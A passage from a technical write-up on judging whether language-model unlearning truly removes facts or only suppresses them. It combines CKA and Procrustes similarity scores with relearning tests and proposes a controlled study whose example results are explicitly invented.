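| High | Yes | A shift shared by all the prompts, or a change in the output weights | Suppression |
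| High | No | Loss of a low-variance feature | Possible removal of something narrow, if the recovery test was strong enough |
| Low | Yes | Reversible distortion, such as a direction shrunk tenfold | Representational change without removal |
| Low | No | Real removal, or a badly damaged model | Removal, if the model still performs well on other material and can learn new facts |

If the information returns in a recovery test, the geometric score is irrelevant to whether unlearning removed it. The score can still show whether suppressing the information involved a large internal change.

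When a recovery test does not bring the information back, the similarity score helps in deciding what to test next. If similarity is high, the next step is a stronger recovery test, because the first one may have been too weak. A low score is a reason to check for general damage like that seen in the Yi-6B runs.

### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would start with knowledge that the researchers control. They could teach a language model several thousand invented facts about people, with half of them as the forget set. The rest would be a matched set about different people, with questions of the same form and length. The study would then need three groups, each with at least ten runs from different seeds:

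- copies of this model after unlearning the forget set
- copies after an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning, with about the same total change in the weights
- reference models that learned only the matched facts

Testing several unlearning methods would show whether a result depends on one of them, but only if they cause the same amount of forgetting. Otherwise, a method could look more thorough inside the model just because it ran for longer. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared methods with equal computing budgets and equal forgetting over three seeds. Methods that restored the model's earlier predictions on the forget set came about twice as close to a reference model as gradient ascent and negative preference optimization did.

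The researchers would compute linear CKA and Procrustes distance between each run and the starting model at every layer. They would do this for the forget prompts, for the matched prompts, and for both sets together to catch shared shifts. As described earlier, they would use last-token activations, equal numbers of prompts, the debiased formula for CKA and a shuffled baseline for Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance without rescaling is also worth computing.

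Confidence intervals should come mainly from the variation between runs, because thousands of prompts cannot make up for only one or two seeds. The usual bootstrap also poorly measures uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It draws prompts with replacement, so the same prompt can fill two rows. That prompt's large inner product with itself then appears off the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where the debiased CKA formula does not exclude it. On average there are about as many of these entries as diagonal ones, so the bias returns. Drawing random halves of the prompts without replacement avoids this.

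The researchers could test for a change specific to the forget prompts by subtracting drift on the matched prompts from drift on the forget prompts, then comparing this difference between unlearned and harmless runs. Unlike the drift ratio used for safety fine-tuning, the difference does not become unstable when both drift values are small.

For the recovery test, researchers would briefly retrain each model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. Because the facts are invented and unrelated, a model cannot learn one half from the other. The researchers would train the reference models the same way to measure how well a model can guess once it knows the style of the answers. Probes would need the same baseline. The researchers should also repeat the test with more retraining and other kinds of text, since one failure to recover the facts is weak evidence that they are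 gone.

Performance on the matched facts would show whether the model had kept the knowledge it should. Checks on other harmless knowledge should go beyond standard benchmarks. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that unlearning can remove harmless knowledge without a noticeable fall in benchmark scores.

The results for one layer chosen in advance might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and each represents an average over ten runs.

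| Invented measurement | After unlearning | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with starting model, forget prompts | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| CKA with starting model, matched prompts | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Procrustes distance, forget prompts | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Procrustes distance, matched prompts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy on forget facts | 4% | 90% |
| Accuracy on matched facts | 88% | 90% |

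Drift is 1 minus CKA. After unlearning, it is 0.022 on the forget prompts and 0.010 on the matched prompts, a difference of 0.012. After harmless fine-tuning, it is 0.008 on the forget prompts and 0.009 on the matched prompts, a difference of −0.001. Unlearning therefore caused an extra 0.013 of drift on the forget prompts. If the difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.011 to 0.015. The same calculation for Procrustes distance gives an extra 0.08, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.09 if the standard deviation is 0.01.

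Both measures detect a change specific to the forget set. A CKA of 0.978 counts as low similarity here because the harmless runs stayed very close to 0.992, though on its own it would suggest almost no change. If CKA on the matched prompts had also fallen to 0.978, the change would look like general drift.

Now suppose that, after relearning half of the forgotten facts, the unlearned models answer 61% of the questions about the other half, while the reference models answer 5%. Unlearning then changed the representation without removing the facts. If the unlearned models had also answered only 5%, the CKA and Procrustes scores would have been the same, but there would have been evidence that the facts were removed, at least for that amount of relearning.

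To test whether the scores predict removal, the researchers would repeat this for many methods and settings. They could then check whether models with lower CKA or higher Procrustes distance recover less than others with the same forget-set accuracy, learning rate and performance on retained material.
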